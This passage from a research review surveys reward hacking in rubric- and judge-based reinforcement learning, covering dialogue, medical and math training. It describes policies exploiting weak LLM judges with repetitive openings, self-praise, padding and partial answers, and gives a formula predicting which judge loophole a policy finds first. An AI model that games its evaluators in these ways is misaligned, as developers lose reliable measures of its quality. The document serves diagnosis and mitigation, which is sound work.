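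Scores fell most on the part of MindEval that measures natural, unrepetitive language. For example, the share of replies beginning with one word rose from almost none to about 60%. That opening wouldn't look wrong in any single reply, so someone checking replies one at a time could easily miss the pattern. Tallying the common openings, closing questions and lengths of a few hundred replies would reveal it.

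The researchers tried two remedies. First, they had the policy hold several turns of conversation with a simulated patient, so that its repetition would appear in the reward model's input. Second, they added about 15,000 examples of the exploits to the reward model's training data. In both cases, the MindEval score still rose and then fell. Against the retrained reward model, the policy found mostly different exploits. Test accuracy did not reveal the two reward models' different weaknesses, since it was nearly the same for both (78.48% and 78.61%).

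Watching for exploits during training worked better. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 read 32 of the policy's replies and looked for suspicious habits among those that the reward model had favoured. It described any new habit, and a smaller model then deducted half a point from each reply that showed it. The final MindEval score was 3.80 instead of 3.37. GLM 5.2 also scored MindEval, which could have inflated this result, but the difference was even larger when Kimi-K3 did the scoring (4.06 against 3.54).

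The problem therefore affects larger judges too. None of these experiments trained the same policy against both a weak and a strong judge, so they don't show how much a stronger judge would reduce the problem.

### Splitting the judge's score into quality and bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple model of what the two lines on the plot measure. For a reply $y$, the judge's score is

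$$J(y)=Q(y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

where $Q$ is true quality, $B$ is the total effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They define reward hacking as a rise in average $B$ while average $Q$ falls or stays flat.

The SOTOPIA-π results illustrate the formula. From the untrained model to the best trained one, GPT-4's goal rating rose by 2.46 points and people's rose by 1.40. If people's ratings measure quality, and GPT-4 and people used the scale in the same way, the other 1.06 points of GPT-4's increase, more than two-fifths of it, are bias and noise. By this definition the result isn't reward hacking, because quality also rose.

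Bias $B$ normally can't be observed directly, so Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bias of their own. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health tasks, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. Replies with a chosen feature, such as self-praise, received a bonus of 0.5, and the researchers tracked the judge's score with and without it. The score without the bonus still came from a judge, so it only approximated $Q$.

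The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. Before training, it scored 42.8 on HealthBench, the medical test. Ordinary training raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Some features took far longer to exploit than others. For each feature, the odds ratio over the first 60 steps is above 1 if the feature was more common in replies that did the task well and below 1 if it was less common.

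| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner if good replies already tended to contain it. This is probably because training made good replies more common, and the feature with them, even before the bonus had much effect. Six runs are few, but the idea matters for dialogue, where many likely exploits are exaggerated versions of good habits. For example, good supportive replies often acknowledge the user's feelings, so if a judge overrates such acknowledgements, the policy may exploit that early in training.

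Short trial runs can also miss exploitation that starts late. A developer who stopped watching after 300 steps would have missed self-praise on both tasks.

### Predicting which weakness the policy will find

An audit can reveal dozens of flaws in a judge, and the policy may never find most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one it will exploit from two measurements made before training. One is how often the starting policy produces a pattern, $p$, and the other is how often the judge wrongly accepts it, $f$. If the policy writes $N$ replies per training step, the pattern's exposure is

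$$E=N\,p\,f$$

which is the number of times per step that training would reward the pattern at the outset.

Suppose the policy writes 256 replies per step. One pattern appears in 4% of replies, and the judge wrongly accepts it 30% of the time, so its exposure is about 3.1. A second pattern appears in only 0.3% of replies, but the judge wrongly accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 0.7. The method predicts that the policy will exploit the first pattern before the second, even though the judge is much more likely to accept the second when it appears.

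The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with seven judges and 14 known patterns of empty answer that some judges mark as correct. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest $f$ in only 6 and the highest $p$ in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of the single measurements gave different predictions, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

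A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge scored 0.979 and was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while another scored 0.933 and was exploited in only one of three. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the pattern that had originally appeared first, the policy exploited a different one, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

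Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO gives a rewarded reply a larger advantage when few others in its group are rewarded. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of replies on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so a successful exploit received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. A developer watching for early signs of exploitation should look first at prompts where the policy usually scores badly.

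These experiments are quite different from dialogue. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, the answers were whole numbers, and the researchers had to fine-tune the policy to produce the patterns because it almost never did so unprompted. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to another pattern that the judge accepted more often.

A similar audit for dialogue would have to measure how much the judge overrates a reply instead of whether it accepts one, since a conversational judge gives scores and doesn't mark answers right or wrong. Before training, a developer could collect a few hundred of the policy's replies, count how often each suspicious habit appears, and measure how much higher the judge rates it than people do. The developer could then start by fixing or tracking the habits that are both common and overrated. Nobody has yet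 shown that this predicts exploitation in conversation, but chatbots already often produce long replies, reassurance and closing questions, so exploitation wouldn't depend on a rare pattern appearing first.

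## Training again with a different judge

The policies in the previous experiments exploited particular judges, but those experiments can't show what training with another judge would have produced. A retraining comparison tests this by repeating the same training and changing only the model that supplies the reward.

The best-documented comparisons reach different results. In a study of instruction following, policies trained with three quite different judges were similar in quality. When a weaker judge was used to train a policy on medical questions, the policy began to get worse less than halfway through the run. Neither study trained a model for open-ended dialogue, but a separate study of emotional-support conversations also compared training judges.

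### Changing only the judge

In a controlled comparison, every run starts from the same policy, uses the same prompts, rubric, settings and seeds, and lasts equally long. An evaluation judge that supplied none of the rewards then scores the starting policy and every trained policy. Without the starting score, the results are hard to interpret. Suppose policies trained with two different judges score 72 and 70. If the starting policy scored 50, the choice of judge hardly affected the gain, but if it scored 69, one judge produced three times the gain of the other.

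The judge's prompt is harder to hold fixed, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Zhang and colleagues compared forms of verdict using two training judges and found that ratings from 0 to 10 helped mainly with the stronger one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares small judges on school mathematics problems and uses a different answer format for one of them because that judge worked better with it. Researchers can use identical prompts to isolate the effect of the model, or tailor the prompts to find out what a developer could get from each model in practice.

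Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which describes training a model to talk with simulated dementia patients, reports that one run takes 3.3 hours on 16 processors and about 40,000 calls to the training judge. Comparing three judges with three seeds each would take nine such runs, or about 30 hours. The medical and scientific runs described below each took about a day and a half on the same number of processors.

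### Three judges, similar scores

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, trained Qwen2.5-32B to follow instructions. They rewrote vague requests as specific scenarios and generated a rubric for each scenario. To compare judges, they trained with Qwen3-235B, the much smaller Qwen3-32B or Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, keeping the requests, rubrics, starting policy and settings the same. Sonnet 4.6 also evaluated all the policies.

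| Training judge | Hard requests | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Training with each of the three judges improved the policy on every test, and the 32-billion-parameter judge produced the best results on two of them. The researchers conclude that a judge's general ability matters less than how reliably it applies the rubric and separates good replies from bad.

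The scores are close, but the gains are small enough that the difference could still matter. On hard requests, the policy gained 3.3 points with Qwen3-32B as the judge and 1.8 with Sonnet 4.6. If that difference is real, training with Qwen3-32B was nearly twice as effective on these requests. The table gives one score per judge and no measure of variation between repeated runs, so the difference could be real or due to chance.

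The policy trained with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge came last or tied for last on all three tests, even though Sonnet 4.6 was also the evaluator, which should have favoured it. Sonnet rewarded longer responses, and more of this policy's answers reached the length limit, which may have lowered its scores. Training with different judges can therefore produce policies that score about the same but behave differently.

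The judges also made opposite kinds of mistakes. The researchers compared 100 verdicts on individual criteria with human annotators' labels. Qwen3-235B wrongly credited 16 criteria and wrongly rejected one, while Sonnet 4.6 wrongly credited one and wrongly rejected 18. Part of this difference in harshness would cancel out under GRPO, which may help explain why the policies ended up so close.

### A weaker judge, a smaller gain

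Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, changed the judge in mathematics training. Their method, SRaR, has the judge decide whether a solution meets each rubric item and which step the item concerns. The policy, Qwen3-8B, then receives a separate rubric reward for each step, along with a reward for a correct final answer.

| Training | Average over six tests | Gain over one rubric score per solution |
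|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 67.26 | −1.70 |
| One rubric score per solution | 68.96 | – |
| SRaR, judge GPT-OSS-20B | 72.53 | +3.57 |
| SRaR, judge Qwen3-4B | 71.00 | +2.04 |
| SRaR, judge Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.86 | +1.90 |

Replacing GPT-OSS-20B with either Qwen judge cut SRaR's advantage over the older rubric method by more than 40%. The smaller Qwen judge produced a slightly better policy than the larger one did, so a judge's parameter count was a poor predictor of policy quality.

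With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the policy matched or beat the one trained with GPT-OSS-20B on two of the six tests, but on Minerva Math it scored 58.46 instead of 64.71, a larger drop than in the average. All three SRaR runs are compared with the same single run of the older method, so the experiment doesn't show whether SRaR would keep its lead if both methods used a weak judge.

In this experiment, the judge supplied only part of the reward. A policy that learned to get high scores from an unreliable judge would still lose reward for a wrong final answer, which limited the effect of the judge's errors. An empathetic reply has no final answer to check, so a dialogue policy usually lacks this protection.

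### A weak judge that made the policy worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately compared judges of different accuracy. They first had candidate judges apply rubrics to the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They then compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows four of the candidates, with errors as a share of all verdicts.

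| Candidate judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. In each subject, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained once with each judge, using GRPO with 16 replies per question. The two runs in a subject differed only in the judge.

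Every 25 steps, the training judge and the reference panel scored the policy's answers to 300 held-out questions. At this stage, the panel credited a criterion only if all three of its members did. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, but had fallen to 0.360 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, both scores rose together.

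**The exploitation rate.** A rising score can reflect both real improvement and mistakes by the judge. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by rubric weight, that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_kN_kJ_k}{\sum_k w_kN_k}$$

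Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects the one worth 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. The measure is conservative, since the rate would be zero if even one panel member had accepted that criterion.

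| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger policies didn't solve the problem. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

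Part of the initial 39% rate may reflect GPT-4o-mini's ordinary mistakes, before the policy had learned to exploit them. The rate can also rise because real improvements are running out, which leaves mistakes as a larger share of the new credit. An independent measure of quality is therefore an important check.

**The reversal on HealthBench.** The researchers tested the medical policies on HealthBench, which uses health conversations and rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, applied the rubrics to the policies' answers.

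| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The other policy kept improving until step 350 and then stayed near its peak. The gap between them was about 0.01 at step 200 and almost four times as large at step 450. Each column comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the exploitation rate and the panel's scores support the same conclusion.

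The two judges had looked closer when the researchers compared their verdicts with those of medical and science experts. On macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives passes and failures equal weight, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. A developer might accept a gap of four to six points for a cheaper judge, without expecting it to change the course of training. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, no better overall than GPT-OSS-120B, so their verdicts are a useful reference but can be wrong.

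Across all four runs, the researchers classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. In 36.0% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer had only implied, or a claim without the required explanation. In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

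The same mistakes could easily occur in dialogue. A rubric for Emily's message might require a reply to recognise both that the quiet is rare and that the rest of her day is tiring, but a judge could give full credit to a reply that says only "Enjoy the peace while it lasts!"

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. Switching to the stronger judge left fewer opportunities for exploitation, but they were of the same kind.

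The panel is expensive to run, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign they could measure from the policy alone, without a judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers per question. They then removed the rubric and measured how much less probable those answers became under the policy. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them.

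The gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, although the judge's score was still rising. A developer comparing two training judges could use the gap to spot a run that has stopped improving before running a full evaluation.

### A better judge couldn't repair the rubric

Even if a judge applies a rubric correctly, training can produce a worse policy when the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained policy with the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it.

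The judges working without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more criteria but also contained more false claims.

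The researchers didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Their rubric-free judges weren't neutral, because their prompt included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The judges also scored conciseness separately. This may have lowered their scores for the trained policy's long answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

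The stronger training judge still helped, cutting the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science, compared with GPT-4o-mini. But retraining with different judges on the same rubric can't show what that rubric omits, because every judge rewards the same incomplete list. For Emily's message, a rubric that rewards acknowledging her tiredness, sounding friendly and inviting her to say more could favour a long reply that does all three but overwhelms her, and replacing the judge wouldn't add a penalty for that.

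### Why the judge mattered more in one study than another

Training length may explain much of the contrast. The *QUBRIC* runs lasted 60 steps, roughly one pass through the data. At step 50 of the medical runs, the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had almost identical HealthBench scores, so Mahmoud and colleagues might have concluded that the judge made no difference if they had stopped there.

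Both studies processed about 130 prompts per step, so their step counts are roughly comparable. Mahmoud and colleagues also used a learning rate about four times that of *QUBRIC*, which usually changes the policy faster. The *QUBRIC* policies therefore probably had much less opportunity to exploit their judges. The SRaR runs lasted 200 steps, at the same learning rate as *QUBRIC*.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues used three fairly capable judges, while Mahmoud and colleagues picked two with clearly different error rates. A finding that policies don't depend much on the judge applies only to judges like those compared, so it gives a developer little reason to switch from a large judge to one with 3 billion parameters.

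The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. If a judge wrongly credits a weak reply, the policy can learn to repeat the pattern that earned the reward. Wrongly rejecting a good reply can slow learning or steer the policy away from something useful. GPT-4o-mini's errors in science were mostly wrong credits, and its exploitation rate there was already 63% at the first measurement. Qwen3-235B's errors in the *QUBRIC* check also tended to be wrong credits, so its good result after 60 steps doesn't show that it would still do well after several hundred.

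The wording of a rubric can make judges more interchangeable. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tried to put the knowledge needed for each verdict into the criterion. Their example of a good criterion requires an answer to explain that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding. A vaguer criterion would ask for a "scientifically accurate explanation" and leave the judge to decide what is accurate. Four judges agreed with a reference judge at an average kappa of 0.72 on criteria that contained the needed knowledge and 0.61 on those that didn't, though the second figure comes from only 59 criteria.

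Specific wording alone doesn't prevent exploitation. In the medical rubrics, about half the weight went to specific statements, yet the policy still exploited GPT-4o-mini. *QUBRIC* also limits each criterion to one requirement, which should prevent a judge from giving full credit for a partial answer, a common mistake in the medical and scientific runs.

*QUBRIC*'s judges checked each criterion in a separate call, while Mahmoud and colleagues' judges checked the whole rubric at once. This difference may matter less, because when Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate calls on medical answers, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

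When answers can be checked, a separate reward for correct ones can make up for a poor judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly gave credit in more than a third of all its verdicts on the medical rubrics, but Xie and colleagues still got a gain in SRaR using a judge from the same series. The tasks and rubrics differed, so this isn't a direct comparison, but SRaR's separate reward for correct answers probably helped.

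Training settings can also change how much the judge matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training a policy of 0.5 billion parameters with judges of 1.5, 3 and 4 billion. With gradient regularization, which discourages changes to the policy that depend on steep gradients, the policy trained with the smallest judge performed as well as one trained with a stronger judge and no regularization. Training took 84 minutes with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and regularization, and 88 minutes with the 4-billion-parameter judge without it. A developer who finds that a weak judge trains a worse policy may therefore be able to adjust the training instead of switching to a stronger judge. This result comes from mathematics problems, and nobody has varied all these factors separately in one study.

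### What happens in dialogue

*MICA* (2026), a study of emotional-support dialogue, is the closest test for conversational training. It compared Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7 as training judges while keeping the policy and settings fixed. The comparison was repeated for four starting policies with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and results were averaged over three seeds. All three judges led to similar performance.

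This is better evidence for dialogue than the instruction-following and mathematics results, and it covers more policies. It suggests that developers may not need to worry much about which large, capable judge they choose. By contrast, RLVER policies trained with the more demanding simulated user did clearly worse on the original test, although only the simulated user's instructions had changed. The two studies differ in many ways, but a developer who can afford only a few training runs might learn more from changing the judge's instructions than from swapping one strong model for another.

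*MICA* also had the judges score the same fixed conversations. Their absolute scores differed, but the scores from every pair of judges had a cosine similarity of at least 0.78. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size, so it is 1 when one list is a scaled-up copy of the other. *MICA* suggests that this agreement in direction explains why the policies performed similarly.

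Two judges' scores can have high cosine similarity and still give different training signals. Suppose one judge scores three replies 6, 7 and 8, and the other scores them 8, 7 and 6. The cosine similarity is 0.97 because all the scores are positive and fairly close together. But under GRPO, the first judge makes the third reply more likely, while the second makes it less likely. The similar performance of the trained policies is therefore stronger evidence than the similarity of the scores.

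None of the three judges in *MICA* was a small model. Training with a 3-billion-parameter judge on DailyDialog produced long-winded, overly accommodating replies, but that experiment did not include a stronger judge for comparison. Neither study therefore measured the effect of replacing a weak dialogue judge with a strong one.

If the judge is weak, the effect may be larger in dialogue than in medicine, because assessing warmth or understanding takes more discretion than checking a medical fact, and experts often disagree about such criteria. *Echo-N1* concludes that general-purpose models are unreliable judges of humanlike and empathetic conversation, even with strong prompts. Its own empathy judge was much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data (69.0%) than on familiar ones, and training can lead a policy to produce unfamiliar kinds of responses.

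Instead of retraining, some dialogue studies use checks that take less compute. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* compares its training reward with a judge from another model family. Bo and colleagues replaced the model behind their simulated user and found that existing methods kept nearly the same ranking. These checks can reveal a judge or simulator with unusual preferences, but they use conversations from policies that are already trained. A new judge could reward a habit that is rare in those conversations, and the policy would have no chance to develop it.

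A direct test would be to train a dialogue policy once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, then have people compare the replies at several points in training. Each run would need several hundred steps, since the medical policies barely differed after 50.

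## Scoring the trained model with judges it was not trained on

Retraining is expensive, so dialogue researchers more often rescore a trained policy with other judges to see whether an improvement that one judge rewarded also appears in another's scores.

Scoring a trained model with another judge takes far fewer resources than training another model. In *How2Everything*, a study of step-by-step instructions, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) put the cost of scoring 7,000 answers with GPT-5 at about $15. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) needed eight processors for about 24 hours to train one conversational policy with reinforcement learning.

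When researchers report that several judges agree, they may mean that the judges rank the policies in the same order, that they all show an improvement, or that they show a similar amount of improvement. Agreement on ranking doesn't guarantee agreement on direction or size. If $s_j(P)$ is judge $j$'s score for policy $P$, and $P_0$ is the policy before training, the gain under that judge is

$$g_j(P)=s_j(P)-s_j(P_0)$$

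The direction is the sign of $g_j(P)$, and the size is its absolute value. Both require the judge to score the untrained policy as well. Ranking trained policies doesn't require that score, so a study can report a ranking without showing that any of the policies improved.

### Three judges of empathetic dialogue

Huang and colleagues use a method called CARE to write a new rubric at each turn. Each rubric divides its weight among understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. In one example, a parent took a son's withdrawal as a personal failure, and acknowledging feelings got the largest weight, 45%. In another, a user was frustrated by a leaking pipe and an unresponsive brother, and practical help got 45%.

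The researchers replaced the original reward in two existing training methods, RLVER and MICA, with this one and called the results CARE(R) and CARE(M). They compared these with four earlier methods, all using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. The table shows the results on EMPA, which tests whole supportive conversations. The EMPA index combines how much, how efficiently and how steadily a simulated person's state improves. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds.

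| Policy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.38 ± 1.06 | 15.95 ± 1.87 | 22.97 ± 2.75 |
| Kardia-R1 | 11.42 ± 0.34 | 12.72 ± 0.91 | 11.76 ± 0.19 |
| PERM | 17.21 ± 1.17 | 14.53 ± 1.03 | 17.29 ± 2.90 |
| RLVER | 26.05 ± 3.37 | 14.65 ± 0.43 | 19.19 ± 1.88 |
| MICA (reproduced) | 52.10 ± 4.12 | 28.11 ± 2.28 | 25.42 ± 1.41 |
| CARE(M) | 94.84 ± 1.08 | 81.20 ± 4.81 | 36.70 ± 4.38 |
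| CARE(R) | 95.77 ± 0.33 | 83.54 ± 3.94 | 38.44 ± 3.96 |

All three judges ranked the six trained policies in the same order, with CARE(R) first and Kardia-R1 last. Their rankings do not fully agree when the untrained model is included.

Whether RLVER and PERM improve on the untrained model depends on the judge. RLVER, which rewards a policy for improving a simulated user's mood, scored 10.67 points above the untrained model under DeepSeek-V4-Pro but below it under Gemini and GPT-5.5. PERM also scored above the untrained model under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though by much less, and below it under the other two judges.

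The drops don't prove that RLVER made the policy worse. Under Gemini, the drop of 1.30 points is smaller than the untrained model's standard deviation, and under GPT-5.5, the drop is only about 1.4 times the untrained model's standard deviation. The untrained model's scores also vary between seeds, so at least part of the variation comes from the evaluation rather than training. The safer conclusion is that RLVER's clear gain under DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't appear under the other two judges.

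RLVER's gain may be largest under DeepSeek-V4-Pro because its reward came from DeepSeek-V3, an older model in the same family that may share its preferences. But MICA's gain was also largest under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so this judge may just spread its EMPA scores more widely.

CARE(R) gained 80.4 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 67.6 under Gemini and 15.5 under GPT-5.5. These figures depend partly on how much of the scale each judge uses. Dividing one policy's gain by another's removes that effect, because any constant or multiplier in a judge's scores cancels, as it does in GRPO. CARE(R)'s gain was 2.2 times MICA's under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 5.6 times under Gemini and 6.3 times under GPT-5.5. The last ratio is unreliable because MICA gained only 2.45 points under GPT-5.5, less than the untrained model's standard deviation. CARE(R) therefore improved more than MICA under all three judges, but how much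 more depends on the judge.

Changing the test can affect the measured gains more than changing the judge. Huang and colleagues used the same three judges on two other tests, and RLVER's gains over the untrained model varied widely across all three tests.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | +37.4 | +45.6 | +33.0 |
| EQ-Bench3 | +1.7 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
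| EMPA | +10.7 | −1.3 | −3.8 |

The policy improved greatly on SentientBench under every judge, but that test uses the same kind of simulated user and emotion score as RLVER's training. On EQ-Bench3, the emotional-intelligence test, the policy barely improved under any judge. A researcher who had changed the judge only on SentientBench might have concluded that the policy had become more empathetic in general.

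Kardia-R1 is a similar case. It improved on its own criteria when GPT-5-mini did the scoring, but on EQ-Bench3 it scored 8 to 19 points below the untrained model under all three judges.

A higher overall score can also hide a lower score for one quality. Every judge scored CARE(R) above MICA overall on EQ-Bench3 but below it for warmth, by 1.2, 2.1 and 2.8 points out of 20. GPT-5.5 even rated CARE(R) less warm than the untrained model, at 7.78 against 9.65.

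The human evidence supports CARE's first place but not MICA's lead over RLVER, which all three judges had found on every test. Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology read conversations and chose the best of three unlabelled replies. Excluding ties, they chose CARE(R) 51.5% of the time, MICA 23.9% and RLVER 24.6%. The difference may come from the task, since people chose among single replies while EMPA and SentientBench score whole conversations. None of the replies came from the untrained model, so the results don't show whether RLVER improved on it.

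The researchers used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge when testing which parts of CARE produced its gains. On SentientBench, the full method scored 91.4. Giving the three kinds of empathy equal weight lowered the score to 64.2, and replacing the turn-by-turn criteria with fixed ones lowered it to 41.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is closely related to the training judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the evidence about which parts matter is less independent of the training judge than the evidence that CARE works.

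### When the judge also plays the user

In a test with a simulated user, the same model may play the user and produce the score. Replacing that model then changes the conversation as well as the scoring. The new user may reveal more about the problem, accept advice sooner or end the exchange earlier, and the policy will reply differently.

This makes SentientBench scores hard to interpret, because they come from the simulated user's emotions. In its evaluation set-up, the CARE paper names three judges but no separate model for the user. The untrained policy scored 9.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 7.6 with Gemini and 31.9 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may have judged the same behaviour more leniently, or it may have played a user who was easier to help, and these scores don't show which.

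GPT-5.5 may not have been more lenient. CARE(R) had a higher average score with GPT-5.5 than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (96.5 against 91.4), but a much smaller share of its conversations counted as successes with GPT-5.5 (30.3% against 72.3%). A user who changes mood more gradually, or finishes conversations differently, might produce this pattern.

EQ-Bench3 is a cleaner test of the judge because it uses role-play and transcript analysis, which Huang and colleagues contrast with tests that rely on an interactive simulated user. On EQ-Bench3, CARE(R) gained 13.4 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 16.2 under Gemini and 5.6 under GPT-5.5. These gains are much smaller than those on EMPA, but they make it less likely that CARE's improvement depends entirely on the choice of simulated user.

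Researchers can separate the roles of judge and conversation partner by saving a set of conversations and having every judge score the same transcripts. They can then keep the judge fixed and generate new conversations with different users. RLVER used the first method, giving its original and demanding simulated users the same replies. Yu and colleagues changed the judge and the conversation partner in separate experiments.

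### Five evaluators and five conversation partners

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the SOTOPIA tasks, the role-plays with private goals that SOTOPIA-π also used. They first trained it to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o. GPT-4o also read complete conversations and scored how much each line contributed to the speaker's goal, the relationship and the exchange of knowledge. They trained a reward model to predict each line's average score from the conversation up to that point, and used its predictions as the reward for GRPO.

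GPT-4o wrote the examples, labelled the training data and was also the main evaluation judge. To test whether the improvement depended on GPT-4o, the researchers rescored the policy with four other models. In a separate experiment, they kept GPT-4o as the judge and changed the model playing the other character. The table shows how much goal completion, scored from 0 to 10, improved over the imitation-trained policy.

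| Model | Gain with this model as judge | Gain with this model as partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.05 | +1.48 |
| GPT-4 | +1.49 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +1.29 | +0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.92 | +0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.86 | +0.76 |
| Imitation-trained policy | – | +0.99 |

The choice of judge made little difference to the conclusion. Scores rose under all five judges, and the gain was larger under Claude than under GPT-4o. Changing the conversation partner had a much larger effect. With Claude as the partner, the gain in goal completion almost disappeared, and the average over all seven SOTOPIA dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24. Rescoring the original conversations alone would not have revealed this dependence on the partner. The policy may have learned tactics that work only on some partners.

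The partner also affected the results of a simpler version of the method that rewarded only goal completion. The policy trained this way scored higher than its starting point when its partner was GPT-4o, but lower with DeepSeek-V3 (5.57 against 6.00) and slightly lower with Qwen2.5-72B (6.80 against 6.88).

### Does agreement rule out reward hacking?

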